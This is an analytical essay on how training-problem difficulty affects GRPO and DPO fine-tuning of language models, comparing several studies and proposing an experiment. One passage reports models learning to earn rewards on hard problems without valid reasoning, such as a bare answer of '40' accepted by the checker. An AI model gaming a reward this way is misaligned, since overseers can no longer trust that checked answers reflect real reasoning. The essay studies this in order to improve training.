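Training on the hardest tenth beat training on the random tenth by 0.9 to 4.7 points. The gains of up to 47% cited in the abstract are larger than any in the paper's tables. A test on harder competition problems is also weak support, because it has only 15 questions. The model trained on the hardest tenth solved six of them within eight attempts, and the untrained model solved five.

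Pikus and colleagues explain their results by the share of training steps with mixed groups, which was highest for the hardest tenth. This share cannot fully explain the results, because for the two Qwen models and Phi-4, the middle tenth produced mixed groups more often than the random tenth but improved the models less. The random tenth covers the whole range of difficulty, so its greater variety may have helped.

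In another comparison, closer to filtering, they started with 1,000 GSM8K problems and kept only those with a pass rate below 25%, which left between 343 and 409 depending on the model. Removing the easier problems helped Phi-4, which reached 92% accuracy with the subset and 85% with all 1,000 problems, and Qwen3-4B, which reached 84% and 77%. For Qwen3-8B, the difference was only one point.

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Even the hardest tenth of GSM8K includes problems that these models sometimes solve, whereas the harder sets in the other study contain problems that the model failed on every attempt. Dropping the hardest tenth of a dataset, for example, could therefore help one model and hurt another, depending on how often each solves those problems.

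### Wasted computation and actual harm

A problem that the model never solves wastes computation, because the model still has to write a full group of answers to it. In a run with a fixed number of updates, it also takes the place of a more useful problem. Suppose that every answer is wrong in 40% of the groups, and the rest contain both right and wrong answers. Dropping the unsolved problems would raise the share of useful groups from 60% to 100%. A higher score after filtering could therefore come from more useful training, even if the dropped problems had done the model no harm.

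Yadav and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by training for a single pass through the data. Dropping the two hardest levels of MATH therefore removed more than half of the updates without replacing them. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, still solved about 74 more of the 2,680 test problems than when it was trained on all levels. That difference is about 2.6 times its standard error, which is good evidence that the hard problems did harm, though it comes from one run per condition. The 1.8-point gain for the 1.5-billion-parameter model is small enough to be chance.

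When Yadav and colleagues trained all the weights of the smallest model instead of using LoRA, the versions trained with and without the hard problems performed about equally well. They describe this as confirming that the hard problems do harm, but equal scores show only that those problems were unnecessary. LoRA may therefore have contributed to the harm.

Their reward may also have contributed. It scored some failures lower than others, so a group with no correct answers could still change the model. For a problem at the hardest level, a wrong answer scored −2.3 and a response with no readable answer scored −6.0. Ignoring small adjustments for format, a group with three wrong answers and one unreadable response has a mean of about −3.2, which gives each wrong answer an advantage of +0.58 and the unreadable response −1.73. Training therefore makes the wrong answers more likely. With a reward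 of 1 or 0, all four responses would have scored 0 and the group would have had no effect.

Such groups were probably common, because after training on all levels, the smallest model gave no readable answer to about 20% of the hardest test problems. Rewarding wrong answers for their format could therefore have caused part of the decline that Yadav and colleagues attribute to limited capacity.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* found a different source of harm by training models on one problem at a time, with ten problems from each difficulty level. Easy and medium problems usually preserved or improved accuracy on other problems. Some hard problems also improved it, but many reduced it sharply, sometimes below where it was before training. The models learned to get rewards on these problems, but often without valid reasoning. One model answered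 a geometry problem with "40" and no working, and the checker accepted it because 40 was correct.

Lucky answers make up a larger share of correct answers as problems get harder. Suppose a model guesses the right number 2% of the time when its reasoning fails. If it solves a problem properly in half of its attempts, only about 2% of its correct answers are lucky. If it solves the problem properly in 1% of its attempts, about two-thirds of its correct answers are lucky. A single lucky answer in a group of eight would also receive a large advantage of +2.65.

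A lucky answer has much the same effect as a wrong label, because the model gets a reward for reasoning that will fail on other problems, even though the answer key is correct. Here too, "too difficult" and "mislabelled" are hard to separate, because the problem's difficulty makes the reward misleading. Problems that the model almost never solves have the greatest potential for harm, while those it never solves, even by luck, only waste computation.

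Training only on hard problems can also do harm because easy problems are missing. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) trained models this way and found that it helped them solve new problems within 128 attempts. When the study extended training from 512 to 2,048 steps, first-attempt accuracy fell because the models forgot how to solve easy problems. Their success rate within 128 attempts kept rising on problems they could not solve before training. The models were therefore still learning from the hard problems, and they lost accuracy because they had no easy problems to maintain older skills. A mixture of easy and hard problems might have avoided this loss.

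### Differences between checkable answers and preference pairs

Evidence that GRPO wastes computation on very hard problems does not show whether difficult pairs do harm in DPO, because the two methods treat their hardest examples in opposite ways. With right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO makes no reward-driven update on a problem that the model always fails. DPO gives its largest gradient weights to the pairs that the model most clearly ranks wrongly. Dropping unsolved problems from GRPO may save only computation, while dropping the pairs with the highest validation loss from DPO removes some of the pairs that influence the model most.

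Pass rate and validation loss also measure different abilities. Pass rate measures whether a model can produce a correct answer, while validation loss measures whether it can recognise the better of two. A model might recognise the better of two translations without being able to write either, so the example would be hard for GRPO but easy for DPO. It might also be able to add two long numbers step by step but fail to see which of two totals is correct when no working is shown. That example would be easy for GRPO and hard for DPO.

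Mathematics problems and preference data also differ in how reliable their labels are. A mathematics problem usually has one correct answer, so a low pass rate mostly reflects the model's ability, apart from occasional errors in the answer key. Wrong or contested labels are much more common in preference data, so removing difficult pairs can help by removing some of those labels.

Even within GRPO, the measure of difficulty matters. Wibisono and colleagues found easier examples better, but they defined difficulty by the gap between reward scores. The result from Pikus and colleagues concerns pass rates, so the two findings do not contradict each other.

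The two kinds of training are most alike when the preference pairs come from the model's own answers, as in LLM-jp-4. Four equally bad answers to a prompt produce no useful pair, just as a group of all-wrong answers produces no advantage in GRPO. To test whether the GRPO findings apply to such pairs, researchers could sort prompts by how many of a model's sampled answers a reliable checker accepts, then train the model with DPO on equal numbers of pairs from each difficulty level. Adding pairs from rarely solved prompts to a fixed set of easier pairs would leave the model's score unchanged if those pairs were merely uninformative, and would lower it if they were harmful.
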